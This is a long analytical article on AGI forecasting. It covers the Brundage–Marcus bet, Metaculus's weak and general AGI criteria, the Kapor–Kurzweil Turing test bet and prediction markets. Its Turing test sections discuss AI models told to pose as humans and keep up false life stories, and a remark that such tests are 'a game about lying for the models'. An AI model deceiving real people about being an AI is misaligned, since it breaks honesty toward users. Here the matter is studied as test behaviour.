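Novels should be easier. The AI needs to handle only text, and current models can take in a whole book at once. A judge could still dispute whether a model answers "reliably", particularly on questions about motive, where careful readers disagree.

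The result of the game task depends heavily on the software between the model and the game, which can describe the screen in words, keep a map, or pause the action while the model thinks. The terms allow some tailoring, so a tool that works with any game should be acceptable, but one built for a particular game should not. The time limit is also ambiguous, because an AI can play a thousand copies of a game at once and learn from all of them, getting a thousand hours of practice in one hour. That is within "a few hours" by the clock, but a judge who cares whether the AI learns as quickly as a person would count the total hours of play.

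### Biographies and legal briefs

These two tasks test the weakness that Marcus mentions most often. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) lists "not make stuff up" first among the things that smart people can usually do and machines still struggle with.

The terms disqualify a biography or obituary for fabrications only if they are "obvious" and have no basis in reliable sources, so a wrong middle initial might not matter. An AI that can search the web can also check each claim before it finishes. The comparison with the *New York Times* may be a bigger obstacle. Its obituary writers telephone relatives and former colleagues, and an article based only on published sources may be accurate but still read like an encyclopaedia entry. The judges will have to decide whether "quality" includes new reporting.

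The ban on invented cases is the easiest condition on the list to check, because a developer can have a program look up every citation in the law reports and remove the false ones. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with cases that an AI made up, but those incidents mostly show what happens when nobody checks, and are weak evidence of what a careful system could do with a budget of $1 million.

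An AI can satisfy that condition and still mislead a court, for example by citing a real case for a ruling the judge never made. The terms mention only invented cases, so Marcus would have to argue that such a brief isn't "cogent". Persuasiveness is also a matter of opinion. The best test would give experienced judges or law clerks pairs of briefs on the same dispute, one by a lawyer and one by an AI, without saying which was which.

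### Books and screenplays

Brundage's prospects are worst on these two tasks. In September 2026, Marcus still listed Pulitzer-worthy novels among the things that only the smartest people can write. Interactive fiction offers some indirect evidence. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks predictions for the year, including one that an AI could turn a single paragraph of instructions into an outstanding game. The high bar was a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as one of the forecaster's favourites, or a visual novel decidedly better than another. Two AI models the forecaster consulted agreed that AI had clearly not reached it.

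The same two models rated it likely that AI had met a lower bar, citing visual novels on sale that their sellers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those games took more human work than writing one paragraph of instructions. The judges of the bet will find it just as hard to tell how much people contributed to any acclaimed book credited to an AI. Someone who generates two hundred drafts and keeps only the best chapters has done much of an editor's work, perhaps without writing a word.

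To avoid this, the judges could commission the books themselves and record every instruction. They would need at least two books, because the terms ask for "fiction and non-fiction". Non-fiction may be harder, because prize-winning non-fiction often depends on years of interviews and on documents that aren't online, and an AI that must work with little human help can't easily visit an archive.

Screenplays are shorter, which helps. But the Academy gives its writing awards to finished films, and the actors and director affect how good the writing seems. The judges would have to compare an unfilmed script with the scripts of nominated films, preferably ones their readers haven't seen.

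Neither task has an agreed cut-off. If readers in a blind test can't tell an AI's novel from recent Pulitzer winners, or like it just as much, Brundage can say it is of Pulitzer calibre. Marcus can answer that prize juries look for originality and that readers often enjoy a skilful imitation.

### Adding up the tasks

To win, Brundage needs AI to pass at least one of the three tasks on books, screenplays and discoveries if it passes the other seven. If it fails one of those seven, he needs two of the three, and if it fails two, he needs all three.

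As an illustration, suppose that discovery and each of the seven tasks have a 90% chance, that books and screenplays have a 30% chance each, and that the result on one task has no effect on the others. Brundage can then win in three ways.

| Books and screenplays | Chance of this | What Brundage needs from the other eight tasks | Chance of getting it | Chance of winning this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
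| Both fail | 49% | All eight | 43% | 21% |
| One passes | 42% | At least seven | 81% | 34% |
| Both pass | 9% | At least six | 96% | 9% |

Together these come to about 64%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They are useful mainly for finding out which assumptions matter.

Brundage's chance of winning rises to 68% if the judges accept a discovery and drops to 28% if they reject it, with everything else unchanged. A disagreement over how much Alpöge helped Claude, or over whether mathematics is science, could therefore decide the bet.

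The other seven tasks matter just as much. Even if AI has a 90% chance of passing each one, it has only a 48% chance of passing all seven. If the chance for each is 80%, Brundage's overall chance of winning falls from 64% to 39%. A strict reading of "bug-free" or "know when to laugh" could hurt his chances as much as AI writing a bad novel.

The tasks are not independent. A model that makes fewer things up will do better at films, biographies and briefs, and a panel that is strict about one task will probably be strict about the rest. This can help Brundage. In the extreme case where the seven tasks all pass together 90% of the time and all fail together otherwise, his chance of winning is about 86%, because he faces one shared risk of failure instead of seven separate ones. But a panel that reads every condition literally could then fail him on most of the list.

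### The score according to Marcus and the forecasters

At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks that year. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him adding that he wouldn't be shocked if the number were zero. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted the prediction as correct, adding "(or maybe any)" after "four". He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

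On 2 September 2026, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He was answering Elon Musk, who had just predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. If Musk is right, Brundage should win easily, since the bet has the same deadline and none of the tasks involves physical action. Marcus said he had twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on such predictions and had heard nothing back.

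That count is now an outdated guide to the mathematics and discovery tasks. Anthropic published its Fermat proof two days later, and the Navier–Stokes, finite groups and Riemann results followed within twelve weeks. None clearly completes a task, so zero may still be right on a strict reading. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and the decision belongs to judges whom he and Brundage did not name in their terms.

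In January 2025, soon after the bet began, 54 Metaculus users collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Their forecast predates all of this evidence, so it does not reflect the odds in December 2026. Metaculus users also predicted the most relevant event since then poorly. In July 2026 they expected a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement they still expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz pointed out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's figure probably lagged behind what they thought.

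People have also expected progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast, made with 60% confidence, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof a little over eight months after that deadline. The bet makes no allowance for results that arrive a few months late. If an AI writes its first great novel in August 2028, it will be too late for Brundage, unless the judges decide that AI could already have written one in 2027.

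## Metaculus's two AGI questions and their lists of tests

Metaculus's two AGI questions use tests with pass marks, such as a percentage of correct answers or a number of rooms in a video game. This avoids most judgments of the kind required by the Brundage–Marcus bet, whose judges will have to decide what counts as a great novel. For each question, forecasters predict when somebody will first publicly describe a single AI system that can pass all four of its tests. Both questions opened in 2020. AI has since gained most of the abilities tested by the easier one, but between early 2025 and mid-2026 forecasters' expected date for that question moved a year and a half later.

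### The tests for "weakly general" AI

Anthony, the user who wrote the easier question, chose tests that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) lists the full conditions.

| Test | Pass mark | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | AI has passed shorter tests with ordinary judges |
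| Winograd schemas | At least 90% on a robust set, such as Winogrande | Ability hardly in doubt |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile of students on the full section, working from images of the pages | Met |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play, using only the screen and standard controls | Not shown |
| Unity | One system does all four | Not shown |

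The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from the time when GPT-4 was new, the 2018 final had four judges, four programs and four people. In each round a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The organisers changed the format in 2019 and then ended the contest, so an AI can now pass only something similar. (Metaculus annulled a separate question about the prize itself.)

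A program so humanlike that all four judges can only guess would still have a 31% chance of fooling fewer than two of them, so "reliably" can't mean passing every time.

AI has done well in shorter Turing tests. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona.

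*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test in which judges identified the AI correctly in 17 of 36 games and wrongly in 16, and could not decide in the other three. The model met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the results are also consistent with judges being able to identify the AI about two-thirds of the time.

Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were not chosen for their expertise, and they made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Few tried either tactic, though an informed judge with 25 minutes probably would.

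A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big", "it" means the vase. With "small" in place of "big", "it" means the box. Such sentences used to be very hard for computer programs.

The SAT is an exam for applicants to American universities, and a math score of 600 was at the 75th percentile in 2016. The question originally also required that the AI's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders could hardly have checked this for a model trained on much of the internet, and Metaculus has since dropped the condition.

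Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which an explorer collects keys in an underground maze. A badly timed jump kills the explorer and points are rare, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little feedback about whether it is making progress.

The unity condition excludes four specialised programs joined together. For example, the system should be able to explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress during the game.

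### Was Atari the only test left?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, wrote on X that AI had met three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported the post on 14 February. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) quotes his joke in March that the AI labs "could do the funniest thing right now".

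Mollick was right about the SAT, since OpenAI reported a mathematics score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-3 was a poor choice for the Winograd test, because OpenAI reported that it scored about 78% on Winogrande, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4. Models have since improved so much that this mistake hardly matters. The Loebner claim is doubtful because it depends on treating five minutes with ordinary interrogators as equal to 25 minutes with informed ones. The essay on the Loebner Prize called the Loebner test the hardest of the four, since a judge who finds a weak point can keep asking about it.

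General-purpose models had failed at the Atari game until then. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played seven Atari games without training on them. It identified the need to fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge but consistently failed to carry out the moves.

GPT-6 Astra has since done much more impressive things in other games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model learned unfamiliar games and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also completed the 3D puzzle game Portal in 24 hours. In September 2026 it won the dungeon game NetHack on its third attempt, using software it wrote to help it play (Kenny 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). Kenny, who says he or she has never won the game, had spent months building similar software for models.

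These results make it likely that Astra, or a model like it, could explore all 24 rooms, but they don't prove it. Astra played NetHack, a turn-based game, through a text terminal. Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time, and the AI has to work from the picture on the screen. Metaculus would probably let a tester pause the game between moves, since the limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of play.

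Someone would also have to pay for the attempt. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the Portal run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's public prices, or about 17 cents per call. At one call per second of play, 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge would cost about $62,000. Astra might need far fewer hours. An AI company could easily afford the full amount, but it would be a lot for a hobbyist.

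Specialised programs play the game well but fail the unity condition. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a program that teaches itself short routines, comparable to crossing a room or going down a ladder. It chooses between these routines and single button presses, which helps it reach places that random movement would rarely find. Wayfarer has the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games of any program that learns from a single stream of play, but it can't hold a conversation or sit an exam.

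A high score in the game would not be enough either, because a player can clear the first level without entering every room. Researchers often train programs to play Atari games using 200 million frames of play, which is more than 900 hours at normal speed and nine times Metaculus's limit.

A chatbot might avoid the problem by writing and training its own game-playing program, as Astra wrote its own NetHack software. Metaculus would then have to decide whether that program was part of a unified system or one of the specialised parts that the question's wording excludes. The question dates from 2020, when no chatbot could have done this.

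### The tests for "general" AI

The second question drops the SAT and the Atari game, makes the conversation much harder and adds a robot.

| Test | Pass mark | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio | Not shown |
| Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
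| MMLU | Average of at least 90% across all subjects | Average met |
| APPS | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt | Probably within AI's ability; companies rarely report scores |
| Unity | One system does all four | Not shown |

In the Turing test, judges must ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and try their best to unmask the AI. One pass is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. An AI could fail for reasons that have little to do with how useful it is. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), which defined AGI by a similar test, warned that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it became extremely capable.

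The car is a detailed display model that hobbyists build from a kit. The AI may use any suitable robot body but must assemble the car by itself. This is the only test on either list that requires handling physical objects, so better chatbots alone won't be enough to pass it.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and OpenAI's models averaged over 90% on it in 2024. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus criteria also requires at least 75% in every subject. That requirement could count against an AI that answers correctly, because MMLU's answer key has many errors in a few subjects, especially virology. By February 2026, the Metaculus wording reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* no longer included the requirement, so forecasters in different years were answering slightly different questions.

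APPS is a collection of programming problems. The AI gets one attempt at each problem, and its program must pass every check. AI companies have largely moved on to harder programming tests. Models that write thousands of lines of working code should solve interview problems easily, but this is an inference because there is no published score.

The Turing test and the car are therefore the main obstacles, and forecasters seem to have expected the Turing test to be passed first. In October 2025 the median forecast for Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, while the median for the whole list was June 2033. The Turing test question requires judges who are well informed about AI, so its test is hardly easier than the one on the list. But only 175 people had answered it, compared with about 1,800 for the full list, and the two groups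 may have had different views.

### Abilities that nobody demonstrates

For both questions, a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system could pass the tests is enough, so nobody strictly has to run them. If people dispute such a claim on the weakly general AI question, Anthony picks two AI experts, and the three of them vote on it. Metaculus usually leaves rulings to its administrators. On the general AI question, a similar committee can declare that a system qualifies even if its developers have made no such statement.

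But someone still has to show that a single system passes every test on the list, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The Loebner contest no longer exists. A high Winogrande or MMLU score doesn't set a model apart when its rivals have one too, and exploring the maze in a 1984 video game has no commercial value. A company might also be reluctant to advertise that its model can pass for a person under questioning.

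The Winograd, SAT and conversation results that Mollick cited came from three different models. A newer model could probably match all three results, and its developers would see each test as a formality. But the question stays open until someone reports results on the full set of tests for one system.

In 2025, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argued that the weakly general question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. This was too generous, because the unity condition excludes combining a language model with a separate game player, and GPT-3 was poor at mathematics. The argument is much stronger in late 2026, when a single model can hold a conversation, do exam mathematics and learn new games.

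Both questions resolve to the day when the system "and its capabilities" first become public, so a model released in 2026 could produce a 2028 date if nobody reported its Atari result until then. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) notes that the forecasts are for when such systems are publicly known, which may be later than when they exist.

### How the forecasts moved

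Early forecasts moved by decades. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the period up to 2023, and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) adds a forecast from that year. Users put a 25% chance on a date earlier than the first one in brackets and a 25% chance on a date later than the second.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
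|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| February 2021 | 2036 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Late January 2025 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
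| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| 6 December 2026 | | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

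The median forecast for weakly general AI has repeatedly been about two years away. Leong reported a little over two years in March 2023, and the median was just under two years in January 2025 and two years in June 2026. In Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), Mollick cites a post by Stefan Schubert and points out that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That comparison depends on the starting point, since The Decoder reported that the forecast in about 2022 was still 2042.

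The median slipped even though AI was improving faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that even AI experts had been too cautious. Much of the slip came from time passing without a resolution. In January 2025 forecasters put roughly a 40% chance on a date before mid-June 2026. Once those dates had passed, only the other 60% of the forecast remained. Half of that 60% lay before about late 2028 or early 2029, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have moved the median to around then. The actual median in June 2026 was slightly earlier, so forecasters had, if anything, become a little more optimistic about the time remaining.

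The early dates passed largely because nobody demonstrated the full list. Some traders on Manifold had expected this. One bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, citing Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified system" rule. A forecaster can think that AI is advancing quickly and still doubt that anyone will soon bother to attempt the Atari game.

That can't be the whole explanation. The forecast date for general AI moved more than three years later between February and October 2025, which suggests that forecasters also became more doubtful about AI itself that year. Over the next eight months, the date for general AI moved four months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved another eight months later. This second delay for weakly general AI looks much more like a problem with the tests.

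Between June and 6 December 2026, the median forecast for general AI moved almost three years earlier, to 15 April 2030. That is nearly the same date as in February 2025, but forecasters had become much more confident that general AI would arrive soon. The February 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI before October 2026, and it did not arrive by then. The passage of time alone would have pushed the median to around 2033 or 2034.

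Metaculus doesn't record why its users changed their minds. Its list of "key factors" includes a November 2026 article predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027, and the big mathematical results of that autumn probably had an effect too. The list is a poor guide, though, because it puts a collapse in AI funding under "hastens" and more reliable AI agents under "delays", which is surely backwards.

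There is no comparable December figure for weakly general AI. The June forecast came before Astra's results in NetHack and on ARC-AGI-3, so forecasters would probably give an earlier date now.

### What a median of April 2030 means

On 6 December 2026, Metaculus users' median date for the arrival of general AI was 15 April 2030, meaning they collectively thought it about as likely to arrive before that date as after it or never. Arrival in 2028 or 2036 would not make them wrong, because the median is not a prediction that general AI will arrive in April 2030.

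The forecast gives AGI slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2030 begins and slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. A headline could therefore accurately call "AGI by 2030" either likely or unlikely, depending on which date it means.

The forecast also has a long tail of late dates. In June 2026, a quarter of the probability was on dates after June 2041, more than eight years after the median, while the earliest quarter ended about four years before the median. In February 2025, users put 1.7% on dates after 2199. This barely affects the median but adds about three years to the average, since those dates are at least 175 years away. The median is therefore a better summary than the average, but it doesn't show how much weight forecasters give to AGI taking decades.

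In a lopsided forecast like this, the single most likely year is usually earlier than the median. Readers can find the chance of AGI by a particular date on the full curve. For example, the June 2026 forecast gave less than a 25% chance of general AI by the end of 2027, the deadline of the Brundage–Marcus bet, even though its median was only five years later.

The forecast is about a system that can build a model car and pass the other three tests, and people may not agree that such a system is AGI. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on it being absurd to call the winning system AGI. That figure is weak evidence, because only seven people had traded and the market's creator will decide mostly by personal judgment. The tests could also be too strict. An AI that could run a company or develop new medicines would not resolve the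 Metaculus question if it had no robot hands, or if nobody gave it two hours with a panel of hostile judges.

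## The Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test by 2029

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first bet that the Long Now Foundation registered. *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out their arguments and the stakes of $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded; if Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. Each interview in the bet lasts two hours, as does the Turing test on Metaculus's list of criteria for general AI.

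### The two arguments

Kapor argued that computers lack human experience because they have no bodies, feelings or awareness, and that people never write down most of what they know about living. A machine that had read a whole library would therefore be an "idiot savant", and a smart judge could expose it by asking about what people learn from life. Kapor could conceive of a computer getting a perfect SAT score, because he thought the exam relied on recall, but he could not conceive of one with a person's imagination.

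Kurzweil argued that computing power and brain scanning were both improving exponentially. He expected engineers to understand how the brain works, and be able to recreate its powers in a machine, "well within thirty years". He thought the machine could then educate itself by reading all human literature. He also thought that no set of tricks would be enough to pass a properly designed test, because a judge can switch to any subject.

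Neither man foresaw how chatbots would develop. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of text instead of copying the brain region by region. Training on text is closer to the library-reading that Kapor thought would fail, but it has worked better than he expected, at least in short conversations. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify an AI. They suggest that such experiences are easy to imitate because people have written so much about them.

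### How the test works

Under the rules Kurzweil published, a committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation picks someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee writes the detailed procedures and appoints three judges and three human participants, who must be strangers to the judges.

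Kurzweil, any other committee member or the foundation can call a test session and provide one computer for it. A committee member who calls an early session has to find the money for it. The foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

Each session has at least three trials. In a trial, every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. All the candidates try to seem as human as possible, and any of them may invent a life story. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer must meet two conditions:

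- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

If the judges rank the computer 1, 3 and 4, for example, its median rank is 3. The ranking protects Kapor against generous judges. If all three judges labeled everyone human but ranked the computer as the least human, its median rank would be 1 and it would fail.

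A computer that judges can't distinguish from the humans could still easily fail a trial. If the judges rank the candidates at random and each labels only the lowest-ranked one a machine, the computer passes 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. The rules don't specify how many trials in a session it must pass, and that number greatly affects its overall chance of success.

| Requirement in a session of three trials | Perfect impostor's chance of passing |
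|---|---|
| Pass at least one | 92% |
| Pass at least two | 59% |
| Pass all three | 18% |

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test in any session before the end of 2029, so early sessions would give him extra chances. The two men can change the rules by agreement, but only to fix something inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

### The GPT-4.5 study

In Jones and Bergen's study, described in the Metaculus section, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their five-minute chats when it was told to play a slangy, introverted young person. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, was taken for the human in 56%. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The interrogators chose ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time. Every AI delayed each reply by a time that depended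 on the length of the messages.

This was a much easier test than the one in the bet.

| | The bet | Five-minute study |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | One computer and three people | One AI and one person |
| Time | Two hours with each candidate | Up to five minutes with both at once |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and online workers |
| Decision | Label and rank all four | Pick the human |
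| Pass | Two of three judges fooled, plus the ranking condition | Interrogators do no better than chance |

Jones and Bergen have since run a 15-minute version with 205 online workers. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human 59% of the time. The rate was again 56% for LLaMa and fell to 17% for ELIZA. Both modern models passed, but the extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, since online workers had picked LLaMa 65% of the time in the five-minute version. The drop from 65% to 56% is small enough to be chance, and it gives little idea of what would happen over two hours. Jones and Bergen list tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, as future work.

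The bet's format favors the computer in one respect. An interrogator guessing between two candidates will mistake the computer for the human half the time, whereas a judge guessing which of four candidates is the computer will label it human three times out of four.

The transcripts also contain clues that most people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi et al., 2026) gave AI models and detection software 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute study and asked them to pick the one between two people. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and the original interrogators were right 55% of the time. The slangy persona cut Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% but barely affected GPTZero's. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge.

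Judges in the bet probably couldn't use such a detector, because the rules require human judges and define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, including an external computer. The judges could still study the clues beforehand, which the students and online workers had no chance to do.

### How a very capable AI could fail

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 posed as people when given only written instructions, which weakens some people's argument that Kapor will win because AI companies train their models to be honest. A trader on Manifold's "AGI When?" market, which borrows the bet's test, argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. But "the Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, adding that they seem to be really good at it. Kurzweil can also choose the computer,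 so if one company's models refuse to pretend, he can use another's. The effort required is a stronger reason to expect Kapor to win. Somebody has to prepare a machine that can keep up a false life story through two hours of hostile questions, and AI companies have as little reason to do that as they have to attempt the Metaculus tests.

Judges might also identify an AI because it shows too much knowledge. In Jones and Bergen's study, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. A model can feign ignorance, but the gaps in its knowledge have to be plausible for a particular person. If judges unmask a computer because it shows too much knowledge, Kapor will win under the rules, but his argument in 2002 was that computers would have too little human experience.

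Expert judges could create the opposite problem by being so suspicious that they label real people machines. The computer needs two "human" labels however the judges label the other candidates. If they call all four candidates machines, the computer fails even if they rank it as the most human. The committee could avoid this by telling the judges to label exactly one candidate a machine, but the published rules don't require that.

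Another change would be to have the human participants answer as if they were machines, so that a truthful "I am an AI" wouldn't show which participant was the machine. At some points in Turing's 1950 paper, a man and a machine both imitate a woman, so both have to deceive the judge. But people can't fake an AI's speed or breadth of knowledge for two hours, so the judges might identify the humans even more easily. The current rules tell the human participants to seem as human as possible, and Kapor would have little reason to agree to change them in a way that helped his opponent.

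Kapor and Kurzweil could also settle the bet without a test. Traders on Manifold have suggested that Kurzweil might concede because nobody will build a sufficiently dishonest AI, or that Kapor might concede because he accepts that AI is capable enough, even if it never poses as a person. Kurzweil has shown that he won't claim victory too easily. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he found the program lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, an article from that year.

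### What a pass would show

The best argument for the Turing test is its flexibility. An AI may have seen the answers to a fixed exam during training, but a judge can ask about anything and follow up on weak answers. Over two hours, a judge could teach each candidate an invented card game and watch how their mistakes change. Conversation alone can test learning, memory and planning if the judge thinks of ways to do it.

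In the five-minute study, only about 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and the most common reasons for a verdict concerned the witness's writing style. One interrogator chose ELIZA as the human because "I don't think AI would be so rude".

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, therefore thought GPT-4.5 succeeded largely through tricks. He pointed out that ChatGPT without a persona did worse than ELIZA, which is true of GPT-4o (21%) but not of GPT-4.5 (36%). Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone can't explain a win, since the AI had to seem more human than the real person beside it. This only partly answers Marcus, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, an AI with the right style can beat a person who writes stiffly.

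Jones and Bergen interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness, specifically of how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human. Other researchers want to stop using human imitation as a goal. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI centre at Cambridge University, summarises a *Science* article that proposes asking instead whether an AI suits its role and empowers the people who work with it, and whether its use benefits society.

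A pass under the bet's rules would be much better evidence of general intelligence than GPT-4.5's result, particularly if the judges were experts who tested more than small talk. A failure would show much less, because an AI that could do most office work and prove famous theorems might still fail by describing a childhood unconvincingly. Turing himself accepted that a machine might do badly at the test because it thought very differently from a person.

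### Why the forecasts disagree

Matthew Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a Metaculus question about this bet, stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Manifold traders have been far less confident. In July 2025 they gave Kurzweil a 60% chance in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a small market that resolves yes only if the foundation announces that he has won. Daniel Reeves's much larger market was at 52% in November 2025 and 54% in June 2026, when the bet was still undecided.

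Differences in wording don't seem to explain the gap. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed a related question with the same title as Barnett's, and traders put that question at 55%.

Metaculus users were also less confident on the site's similar question about a long, informed, adversarial Turing test. Their October 2025 median of May 2029 implies a chance of a little over 50% before 2030. The bet's test may be easier to pass, because its judges need not be experts and the computer can have several attempts. But the much smaller group that answered the adversarial question may also have been more sceptical, or more up to date, than the 525 who answered Barnett's. His question had been open since May 2020, and some of its forecasters may not have returned to it for years.

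The long wait for a result could hold Manifold's price down. A trader who bought Yes at 54% in June 2026 and believed the true chance was 85% would expect to gain about 57% by the end of 2029, or roughly 14% a year. Someone who could earn mana faster elsewhere might not buy. That return is still high enough to attract some buyers, so the wait probably explains only part of the gap.

A forecast of about 55% is easier to defend if there is only one session, because even a perfect impostor would have a 59% chance of passing two trials out of three, and Kurzweil first needs someone to build one. A forecast of 85% makes more sense if he uses the early sessions, because a perfect impostor would pass at least once about 93% of the time over three sessions under the same rule. Its chances would be higher still if judges found it more convincing than real people, as the interrogators did with GPT-4.5.

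## AGI questions on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Most of Manifold's play-money markets on AGI are about whether AGI exists, or whether a stand-in for it does, such as an AI that can pass a long Turing test. The main real-money contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket are only about whether a company has announced AGI. The two types can resolve differently, because a company could announce AGI without having built it, or build it without announcing it.

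In March 2024, Kalshi notified its US regulator that it intended to list a contract on whether Kurzweil will win his bet that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029.

### Markets on whether AGI exists

About 1,100 people have traded a total of 1.1 million mana (Ṁ) on Manifold's "AGI When?". The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that can pass "a high quality, adversarial Turing test". Manifold refers traders to the Kapor–Kurzweil bet and Barnett's Metaculus question for the details, and describes its own criteria as a draft.

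The question only requires an AI that could pass the test to exist, but somebody would probably have to run a test to convince Manifold. In early 2026 a Manifold trader sold some shares, partly for this reason and partly because leading companies don't want their models to pose as people. The trader expected the market to resolve years after AGI arrives, once a developer willing to let its models do so has caught up.

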